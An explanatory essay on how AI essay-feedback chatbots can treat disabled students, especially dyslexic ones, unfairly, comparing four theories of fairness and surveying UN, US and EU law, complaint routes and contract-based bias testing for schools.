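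Critics object that accommodation leaves the usual arrangements in place and makes each disabled student ask for an exception. *Beyond reasonable adjustments*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, says that adjustments (the British term for accommodations) matter but "are not enough". It blames the system rather than a lack of goodwill. Wonkhe, a higher-education news site, reports on a survey with over 1,100 responses from disabled students, which points to a gap between the adjustments universities agree to and those they deliver.

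The reply is that an adjustment can help Owen this week, while redesigning a degree takes years. A good adjustment can also become the default. In EDUCAUSE Review's *One-Handed and AI-Augmented* (2026), Michael Cassens, a professor who temporarily lost the use of his dominant arm after surgery, argues that universities should build accessibility into everyday practice instead of adding it on. If every student first saw a short, expandable list, Owen wouldn't have to mention dyslexia to get one.

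### Disability justice

Disability justice is a specific framework, not a general term for justice towards disabled people. In *AI Ethics for Disability Justice*, Gaeta traces it to disabled activists in North America who were people of colour, LGBTQIA+ or both. Mozilla Foundation's *Disability justice and AI* credits Sins Invalid, a performance project. According to Gaeta, the framework's two main ideas are that ableism is closely linked to racism, poverty and other kinds of oppression, and that people should address the root causes of harm throughout the life of an AI system, from how its makers imagine it to how others use it.

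If a dyslexic student is Black and speaks a dialect at home, a chatbot's responses may reflect assumptions about the student's race and English as well as their dyslexia. A designer who tests for each of these separately could miss how the chatbot treats that student.

The second idea raises questions that the other views can easily miss, such as whether Owen is asking a chatbot because the university's only specialist tutor has a six-week waiting list, or whether the course could assess historical reasoning without an essay. In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Rua M. Williams of Purdue University says that people work hard to make systems fairer without asking whether the systems cause harm by design. Williams also criticises technology that treats a disabled body as something to correct towards a norm. On this view, the chatbot should tell Owen that readers will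 get lost in his long sentence, but it shouldn't try to make him sound like every other student.

Disability justice is more useful for judging institutions than for judging a chatbot's individual answers. Owen's essay is due on Friday, and an analysis of ableism in universities doesn't help decide whether his comments should come as a list. Rejecting the chatbot altogether would leave him with no comments. Williams replies that people need not abandon technology that fills a social gap, but that it should make the gap more visible and encourage the public to close it. For example, a university that offers a chatbot because it has too few tutors could publish the length of the waiting list. This is a good answer for the university, but it doesn't help the chatbot choose between two comments.

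### Participation in design and testing

The disability movement uses the slogan "nothing about us without us" to demand that disabled people take part in decisions about their lives. "Nothing About Us – Without Algorithms?" (Borsodi, Szenczi and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical synthesis, applies this principle to AI. It argues that disabled people vary so much that many of their experiences are rare in the training data, and that language models tend to smooth out the differences between them. A model might treat a disabled student as a slow reader, for instance, when he reads well but struggles to put his ideas in order.

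Borsodi and colleagues describe technical remedies that rebalance the data before training, change the training itself, or correct the output afterwards. One method used during training penalises a model when its error rate differs between groups, but somebody has to decide what counts as an error. "Split this sentence" may be useful advice to a dyslexic student or a stereotyped reaction to the word "dyslexic", and the method can't distinguish the two unless people have labelled examples. This is one reason to accept the synthesis's conclusion that technical remedies can't replace disabled people's involvement.

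Borsodi and colleagues want disabled people to have an institutional role in designing and auditing AI, and want developers to include fairness measures that account for disability. The company behind Owen's chatbot could pay dyslexic students to help design its comments and examine test results before release. The university could also include dyslexic students when it chooses a product. These steps would give dyslexic students a say in what the chatbot tells Owen, though they wouldn't settle what it should tell him.

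The strongest objection to participation is that it can easily become tokenism. A company could hold one workshop with three dyslexic students, ignore their advice and advertise that it had consulted the community. Williams quotes a saying among disability advocates: "You invite me to sit, but it is still your table." Participants may also disagree with each other, as the autistic interviewees did about the same chatbot advice, so a company could choose the ones who like its product.

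Defenders of participation can answer that participants need real power, such as the right to delay a release, and that the company should publish their advice and its response. When participants disagree, that is a reason to give users a choice of settings. The synthesis doesn't test whether products designed this way give better comments, so that benefit is plausible but unproven. But part of the case for participation doesn't depend on better results, because people can have a right to take part in decisions that affect them even when experts would have decided the same way.

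Britain's Department for Education proposes that the Disabled Students' Allowance, a government grant, should fund nine categories of specialist software only in "exceptional circumstances". It argues that free and built-in tools now do most of the same work. *Cutting Disabled Students’ Allowance software risks a postcode lottery for students* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department held a public consultation but has no record of consulting any independent assistive technology specialist, clinician or disability-led organisation. Smith is a director of the British Assistive Technology Association and has an interest in the outcome, but the information about the department's records comes from a freedom of information request.

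### The enabling dilemma

A chatbot that helps a disabled student could still leave them further behind, a problem Naraghi and colleagues call the enabling dilemma. They judge technology by whether it increases autonomy, meaning people's capacity to decide, plan and act towards their own goals. AI can increase a disabled person's autonomy, but poverty or racism may prevent them from benefiting. Other people also use AI, so expectations of everyone may rise. Naraghi and colleagues therefore look at relative autonomy, which compares disabled people's control over their lives with that of the people around them.

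Suppose Owen used to need 12 hours for an essay and his classmates 8. With a chatbot, he needs 9 and they need 4. If the course still sets two essays a term, Owen saves six hours. But lecturers who notice that most students finish early might set four essays. The classmates would work 16 hours, as before, but Owen's total would rise from 24 hours to 36. If the workload rises until the classmates are as busy as they used to be, Owen's new total is

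$$H_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{old}} \times \frac{t'_{\text{Owen}}/t_{\text{Owen}}}{t'_{\text{class}}/t_{\text{class}}} = 24 \times \frac{9/12}{4/8} = 36$$

where *t* is the time per essay before chatbots and *t*′ the time with them. Owen ends up worse off whenever the chatbot cuts his time by a smaller proportion than theirs. If it cut his time to 5 hours, his total would fall to 20, and he would catch up a little.

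Nobody knows which outcome is more common. Naraghi and colleagues describe the dilemma by interpreting 48 web documents, all coded by one person, so their study can't measure how often each outcome occurs. Cassens, who is disabled, found that dictation saved him typing, but correcting its mistakes with one hand used up more of the saving than he expected. There is some evidence that AI can narrow gaps. In an experiment cited by Borsodi and colleagues, ChatGPT improved less skilled participants' performance on logic problems, although users overestimated how well they had done. But disability is not the same as low skill, and EDLI's *Reframing AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that few studies of AI in universities include neurodivergent students and that those measuring effectiveness are usually not rigorous.

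Ability bias makes the worse outcome more likely. If Owen gets fewer comments on his reasoning because he mentions dyslexia, as the test on identical essays suggests he might, he gains less than his classmates from the same product. That difference matters because students compete for grades and jobs, although only his own progress may matter when he is learning for its own sake. A university should therefore check how long the work takes disabled students before it raises its expectations because of AI.

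### Chatbots as assistive technology

Some universities would rather students didn't use chatbots at all. *Ableism and ChatGPT*, a March 2023 post by the philosopher Mich Ciurria on the Blog of the APA, made an early case that such restrictions can be ableist. The World Health Organization defines assistive technology by whether it promotes inclusion and participation, and ChatGPT can help people who struggle with spelling, grammar or organising their thoughts. To those who call this an unfair advantage, Ciurria replies that privileged people also depend on support but don't notice it. Chatbots can be assistive even though non-disabled students use them too, as is the case with captions. Stricter policing would mostly hurt disabled and disadvantaged students, whom teachers already punish too often.

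However, Ciurria doesn't welcome chatbots. If everyone uses them, fluent standard English may become compulsory, and people who write differently may have to hide it. Ciurria calls this a form of eugenics because it could eliminate ways of communicating that disabled people use. That is a very strong word for a change in writing style, but the worry applies to Owen. A chatbot that polishes every sentence may get him a better mark but make his own way of writing seem less acceptable. Ciurria would prefer universities to value more kinds of writing, so that students have less reason to use a chatbot.

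The argument has become more urgent because universities are redesigning their assessments. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the Office for Students, England's university regulator, expects secure assessment to mean AI-free testing in many cases. Fleming, who works for the regulator, and Harrison-Graves explain why in *Making AI work for students* (2026), which draws on research with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff. Many students worried about letting AI do their thinking, and were frustrated that universities apparently couldn't tell AI-generated work from human work. Fleming and Harrison-Graves accept that AI removes barriers for some disabled students, and say that assessment must be accessible. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), the provost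 of a private university in London criticises the push for in-person exams.

Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, defends students like Owen. At least one in five UK students reports a disability, and many use the tools that universities now treat as a threat. Morgan calls the legitimate use "mediated authorship", in which the student supplies the thinking, judgement and argument, and the tool helps put them into writing. Blunt rules and detection software cannot reliably distinguish this from having a chatbot write the essay. The International Center for Academic Integrity warns that detectors could disproportionately flag students whose writing differs because of dyslexia, autism or assistive technology. Owen may then give up help he is allowed to use because he fears a false accusation.

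Assessments designed to prevent students from using AI can create new barriers for disabled students. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that replacing essays with oral exams will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding. Another disabled student might do better in an oral exam than in an essay, so the change could move the disadvantage from one disabled student to another. Offering a choice of formats would help both.

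The charge of ableism is convincing against a blanket ban, which would stop Owen from getting comments that a classmate might get from a parent with a history degree. It is much weaker as an objection to all restrictions, because the university has a good reason to check that he can build a historical argument himself. *Reasonable adjustments for neurodivergent students in higher education* (Morgan, 2026) similarly argues that a chatbot may be a reasonable adjustment when the barrier lies in written expression rather than reasoning. Whether the law requires it is a separate question. In Trevs Magazine's *Assistive not generative* (2026), a disabled student who relies on assistive AI also refuses to let it do the thinking or arguing.

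For Owen, this means the chatbot may tell him, as a tutor would, that he hasn't shown that bread prices caused the revolution. If it then supplies the missing evidence and explains the connection, it has done the work the essay assesses. Morgan favours the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, in which students take some assessments under controlled conditions and use AI in others. The University of Bath has a similar model. The controlled assessments would be fair to Owen only if he could still use ordinary support, such as extra time or text-to-speech.

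Calling a chatbot assistive technology should also raise the standard it has to meet. According to slides from the University of Toronto Mississauga, language models are "not built, evaluated or governed like assistive tech". A screen reader that skipped difficult paragraphs would be unacceptable, and a chatbot that leaves out criticism of Owen's reasoning has a similar defect. But if the label leads officials to conclude that a free chatbot does the job of specialist software, they may stop paying for that software, as the British proposal shows.

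### Four verdicts on the same essay

The table applies the four views to some answers that Owen might get.

| Answer | Equal treatment | Accommodation | Disability justice | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dense paragraphs on both faults, as for any student | Fair | Unfair if he can't use them easily | Keeps a format built for others | Who chose the format? |
| A short list covering both faults, given because he is dyslexic | Unfair unless others get the same | Fair | Useful, but leaves the causes alone | Did dyslexic students help design it? |
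| Praise and advice to write shorter sentences | Unfair if others hear about the bread prices | Unfair | Unfair | Dyslexic testers should be able to stop it |
| The essay rewritten in polished academic English | Fair if everyone gets a rewrite | Unfair, because it does his work | Pushes him towards one "correct" style | Do dyslexic students want this? |

The third answer fares badly under every theory of fairness, and it most resembles the feedback models gave when a prompt mentioned a learning disability. A company can therefore start correcting such feedback without first deciding which theory is right.

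The clearest conflict is over the second answer. Supporters of accommodation want the chatbot to act on the word "dyslexic", while supporters of equal treatment want it to ignore the word. The chatbot could avoid much of this conflict by asking every student, "Would you like a short list or full comments?" Owen would get the format he needs, everyone would have the same choice, and the comments on bread prices would stay the same in both versions. Dyslexic students could help decide which formats to offer.

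The four views are harder to reconcile when money is short. Suppose the university can afford either a chatbot licence for all students or another specialist tutor for dyslexic ones. Equal treatment favours the licence, and disability justice probably favours the tutor. Supporters of accommodation would choose whichever did more to help dyslexic students reach the same standard as their classmates. Supporters of participation would want Owen and other dyslexic students to have a vote.

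## Legal duties of schools and suppliers

Disability law bars schools from giving a student less because of a disability, and sometimes requires them to make accommodations so that the student can learn as much as others. Most of these rules predate chatbots, but they apply whether a teacher or a program comments on an essay. The strictest education rules in the European Union's law on AI cover grades, admissions and placement, but not ordinary tutoring.

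### The UN convention

Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* obliges ratifying governments to combat stereotypes about disabled people "in all areas of life", promote awareness of their capabilities, and foster respect for their rights at all levels of education. A government that gave schools a chatbot that kept telling stories about brave, lonely children in wheelchairs would be working against this duty. The article is weaker on private companies. It requires governments only to encourage the media to portray disabled people appropriately, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as media.

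Article 24 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises a right to education without discrimination. Governments must ensure reasonable accommodation and individual support, and education should develop disabled people's abilities "to their fullest potential". Lowered expectations of disabled students are hard to reconcile with that aim.

A student generally can't use the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to sue a chatbot company, so its effect depends on national law. The EU and all its member states have joined the convention, and EU courts interpret equality law in line with it. The United States signed it in 2009, but in 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of the two-thirds majority needed to ratify it, so American students rely on domestic law.

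### Three American laws

| Law | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (1973) | Schools and colleges that receive federal money | No discrimination because of disability; public schools must also provide an appropriate education |
| Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA, 1990) | State and local governments, including public schools, with or without federal money | No discrimination because of disability |
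| Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA, first passed in 1975) | States and public school districts | Special education and an IEP for every eligible child |

Section 504 and IDEA both require a "free appropriate public education" but set different standards for it. Under Section 504, a school must meet disabled students' individual needs "as adequately as" it meets the needs of others, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This standard involves comparing students, much like a paired-prompt test, while IDEA's is based on the progress of one child. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an IEP must be reasonably calculated to enable "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". The Court rejected the view that slightly more than minimal progress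 is enough, and wrote that every child should have the chance to meet "challenging objectives".

The *Endrew F.* standard protects students against very low goals much better than against slightly low ones, because judges ask whether a plan is reasonable, not whether it is ideal. A plan that asks a girl with Down syndrome to recognise 20 common signs, when she already reads short newspaper articles, would probably fail. But if a modest bias led a chatbot to draft a target of 16 long words for Jonah instead of 18, a court would probably accept it.

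The Education Department's guidance on AI is no longer in force. Its Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which investigates complaints against schools, published the guidance in November 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The online copy now carries a notice that the department has formally rescinded it. The document described 21 invented cases that could justify an investigation, including these three:

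- A school has AI write Section 504 plans for all its students with diabetes. Nobody reviews the plans, which are almost identical and sometimes don't match a child's needs.
- Software trained on a district's old IEPs recommends separate teaching more often for Black students than for white students with similar needs.
- An adaptive test gives easier questions to a student with ADHD because he answers slowly, and the low score keeps him out of a programme for gifted students.

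The adaptive test case comes closest to showing lowered expectations, though the software reacts to the student's speed, not to a disability label. None of the 21 cases concerns the depth or tone of a chatbot's comments.

The rescinded guidance never had the force of law, and NAACP LDF's *Policy Watch* points out that when the government withdraws such documents, the laws they interpret remain in effect. Courts may still find the interpretations persuasive. But schools and parents have lost an official account of what OCR would investigate, so they can't predict as easily how OCR will treat a complaint about AI.

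### Accessibility and equal content

Accessibility duties concern whether a disabled student can use the chatbot. For example, a blind student must be able to find the text box and hear the answer with a screen reader. The ban on discrimination also covers the content of the answer. The chatbot that left out the derivation of the Black-Scholes equation after a request about a screen reader could have been accessible, because the user could read everything it wrote.

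Accessibility is easier to check than ability bias. In 2024, the US Justice Department issued a rule under Title II that adopts an international checklist, WCAG 2.1 at level AA, for the websites and apps of public bodies, including schools. An auditor can check points such as colour contrast and keyboard control one by one. There is no equivalent checklist for whether a chatbot gives dyslexic students enough criticism of their reasoning, so a supplier's accessibility report is not evidence that its product is free of ability bias.

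The two duties sometimes overlap. In another of OCR's hypothetical cases, a university gives a deaf engineering student AI captions that garble the technical terms, so the student can't follow the lecture. OCR treated this as a possible failure to provide an aid the student needed, and the university couldn't have defended itself by showing that the captions appeared on time.

### What the EU AI Act covers

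The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their suppliers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and allow human oversight. Four uses in education are high-risk: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

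The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify evaluation that counts towards a grade or qualification as high-risk, but not feedback that helps a student improve. The table applies this distinction to several tools.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A language app that students choose to use themselves | No | No school requires it, and it leads to no certificate |
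| A learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD | No | It supports learning and doesn't determine grades |
| A tutor that adjusts the difficulty of exercises | No | It makes no final decision about the student's education |
| A learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide grades | Yes | Its output affects the final evaluation |
| A tool that recommends a course level, taking dyslexia into account | Yes | A mistake could limit what the student learns later |

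A teacher's power to overrule the tool doesn't change its classification.

The learning companion is a troubling exception. The Commission's example includes ordinary accommodations, text-to-speech and larger fonts, but also adjustments to the learning materials and pace. A stereotype could lower expectations through those adjustments, and the product is designed on the assumption that its users are neurodivergent. The distinction between exercises and courses is also less clear in practice. A tutor that gives a dyslexic student slightly easier exercises every day for a year could hold her back as much as a tool that places her in a lower course, but only the placement tool would be high-risk.

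An ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is therefore not high-risk merely because students use it for tutoring. According to the European Commission, it may still be high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Forbidding grading in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed teachers grading exams. A school can also take on a supplier's duties if it turns a tutoring chatbot into a grading system.

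This reading would bring many general-purpose chatbots under the strict rules, but it may be revised or rejected. The European Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

The strict high-risk rules for education also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school could therefore use an older grading tool for almost four more years before the rules applied to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year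 the whole Act takes effect, because the rules for AI in certain products start later.

Two other provisions also apply to tutoring tools. Suppliers and schools must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but under the 2026 amendment they need not guarantee any particular level. The amendment also allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. Before using such data, a company must consider whether invented or anonymised data would do. Invented data is usually enough for paired-prompt tests, since researchers can add "has dyslexia" to a prompt about a student who doesn't exist, so privacy law is a poor reason not to run them.

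### A tool that criticises labelled students less

Suppose a public school district in the United States buys an essay-feedback tool that reads each student's special-education status from the school's records. The tool praises Ruth, a 14-year-old with dyslexia, and advises her to write shorter sentences. Classmates with similar essays are also told that their evidence is weak. The test on 600 essays makes such a pattern plausible, though it measured words rather than the number of criticisms. Ruth's family and others could complain in several ways.

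| Route | Who can use it | Usual time limit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to OCR | Anyone, including a teacher | 180 days | An investigation and an agreement to change the practice |
| State complaint under IDEA | Any person or organisation | One year | An order to correct the problem |
| Hearing under IDEA | Parents or the district | Two years | Extra teaching or a better plan, but no damages |
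| Lawsuit under Section 504 or Title II | The student, through her parents | Varies by state | A court order, and sometimes money |

The IDEA routes help only if the tool affects Ruth's special education, for example because her IEP has a writing goal. A family must normally go through an IDEA hearing before suing for something the hearing could provide.

The complainants would have to show that Ruth has a disability, that the law covers the school, and that she received worse service because of her disability. Causation is the hardest to prove, because Ruth sees only the comments on her own work. A paired-prompt test could supply the evidence. Suppose the district tested the same 30 old essays with and without her label, and the average number of comments on reasoning fell from 2.4 to 1.5 with the label. The essays could not explain the difference. This evidence would be especially useful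 under Section 504, which prohibits discrimination "solely by reason of" disability, because only the label changed.

A discrimination claim does not require proof that the company or the school disliked disabled students. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court observed that discrimination against disabled people most often results from "thoughtlessness and indifference". Failing to test a chatbot properly fits that description well.

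The school could reply that gentler comments are an accommodation. This is a good defence if Ruth's IEP team considered her needs and decided that she should get two comments at a time. It is much weaker if the tool chose based on a label, because both Section 504 and IDEA require decisions about the individual student. The defence also would not explain why the comments on evidence disappeared. The school might have more success arguing that the harm was small, particularly if Ruth's teacher discussed her evidence with her in class.

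Winning damages is harder than getting a school to change its practice. Courts generally require proof of intentional discrimination, and for many it is enough that the school knew a violation was likely and failed to act. Some courts held students to a stricter standard, bad faith or gross misjudgment, until the Supreme Court rejected it in 2025 in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools*, a case about a girl with epilepsy whose school refused to teach her in the evening. Ruth's parents would therefore strengthen their case by sending the test results to the district in writing, because the district could no longer say it didn't know if it kept using the tool unchanged. Damages under Section 504 don't cover emotional distress, so the family might recover little more than the cost of a tutor.

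The district would be the main defendant. Federal regulations prohibit it from discriminating "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so it can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that a company wrote the software. The supplier is harder to hold liable. Section 504 covers recipients of federal money, and a company that sells a product to a school probably isn't one. Title II of the ADA covers only public bodies. Title III covers private businesses open to the public, but courts disagree about how far it applies to online services.

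An employment case shows one way suppliers could become liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant with anxiety and depression sued Workday, which makes hiring software, for discrimination based on disability, race and age. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. The same argument may not work for school software, because the ADA's employment rules expressly cover an employer's agents and Title II has no such wording.

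Suppliers can also face penalties for what they promise. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. A company that advertised "unbiased feedback for every learner" without testing that claim would take a similar risk.

If Ruth went to school in the EU, the rules that applied would depend largely on how the teacher used the tool's comments. If the comments only helped her revise, the tool would not be high-risk, and she would rely mainly on national equality law, because the EU's main directive on disability discrimination covers work and vocational training but not ordinary schooling. If the tool's reports influenced her grades, the supplier would have to examine its data for bias once the high-risk rules applied. Her parents could complain to the authority that supervises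 AI products, and the national equality body could ask that authority for the supplier's documents, though there may be few if the tool isn't high-risk.

### Complaints, rulings and a proposal for schools

The Supreme Court heard a case similar to Ruth's, although people, not software, caused the problem. Miguel Perez, a deaf student in Michigan, alleged that his school district gave him unqualified aides and inflated grades, which led his parents to believe he was doing well. Shortly before graduation, they learned that he would not receive a diploma. In *Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), the Court allowed him to seek damages under the ADA even though he had settled his IDEA complaint without a hearing decision. It didn't rule on whether the grades were discriminatory, but the case shows how undeserved praise can become part of a legal claim, because it keeps a family from seeing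 that a student isn't learning.

Arundel reports that special-education complaints are increasing and that some experts and educators wonder whether AI is helping more parents write them, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. These complaints concern the services schools provide, so the increase doesn't show that AI tools have become more biased.

A school can prevent some disputes by setting conditions before it buys a tool. The Educating All Learners Alliance (EALA, 2026), a US coalition that includes educators, technologists and district leaders, wants developers to build in accessibility from the start. It judges AI by a framework called SAFE, which stands for safety, accountability, fairness and transparency, and efficacy. Including efficacy is useful because a tool could treat all students alike without helping any of them learn. But the framework's summary of fairness, "Equity,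 Ethics, and Mitigating Bias", doesn't specify what a school should measure or how large a difference it should accept.

A contract could be more precise. For example, the supplier might have to run the same test on 200 essays with several disability labels, and have teachers who don't know which version is which count the comments. If the difference between two versions of the same essay's feedback typically varied by 1.5 comments, the margin of error for the average would be

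$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.2$$

The test would easily detect an average loss of half a comment, but could miss a loss of a tenth of a comment. The supplier would repeat the test whenever the model changed, and the school could stop paying if a gap remained.

The contract should require repairs as well as tests. Because damages often depend on what a school knew, a district that discovers a gap and ignores it is easier to sue than one that never looked. A district's lawyers might therefore advise against testing. If the supplier must fix any gap within, say, 30 days of its discovery and stop the chatbot from using disability labels until then, the district has much less to fear from the results.
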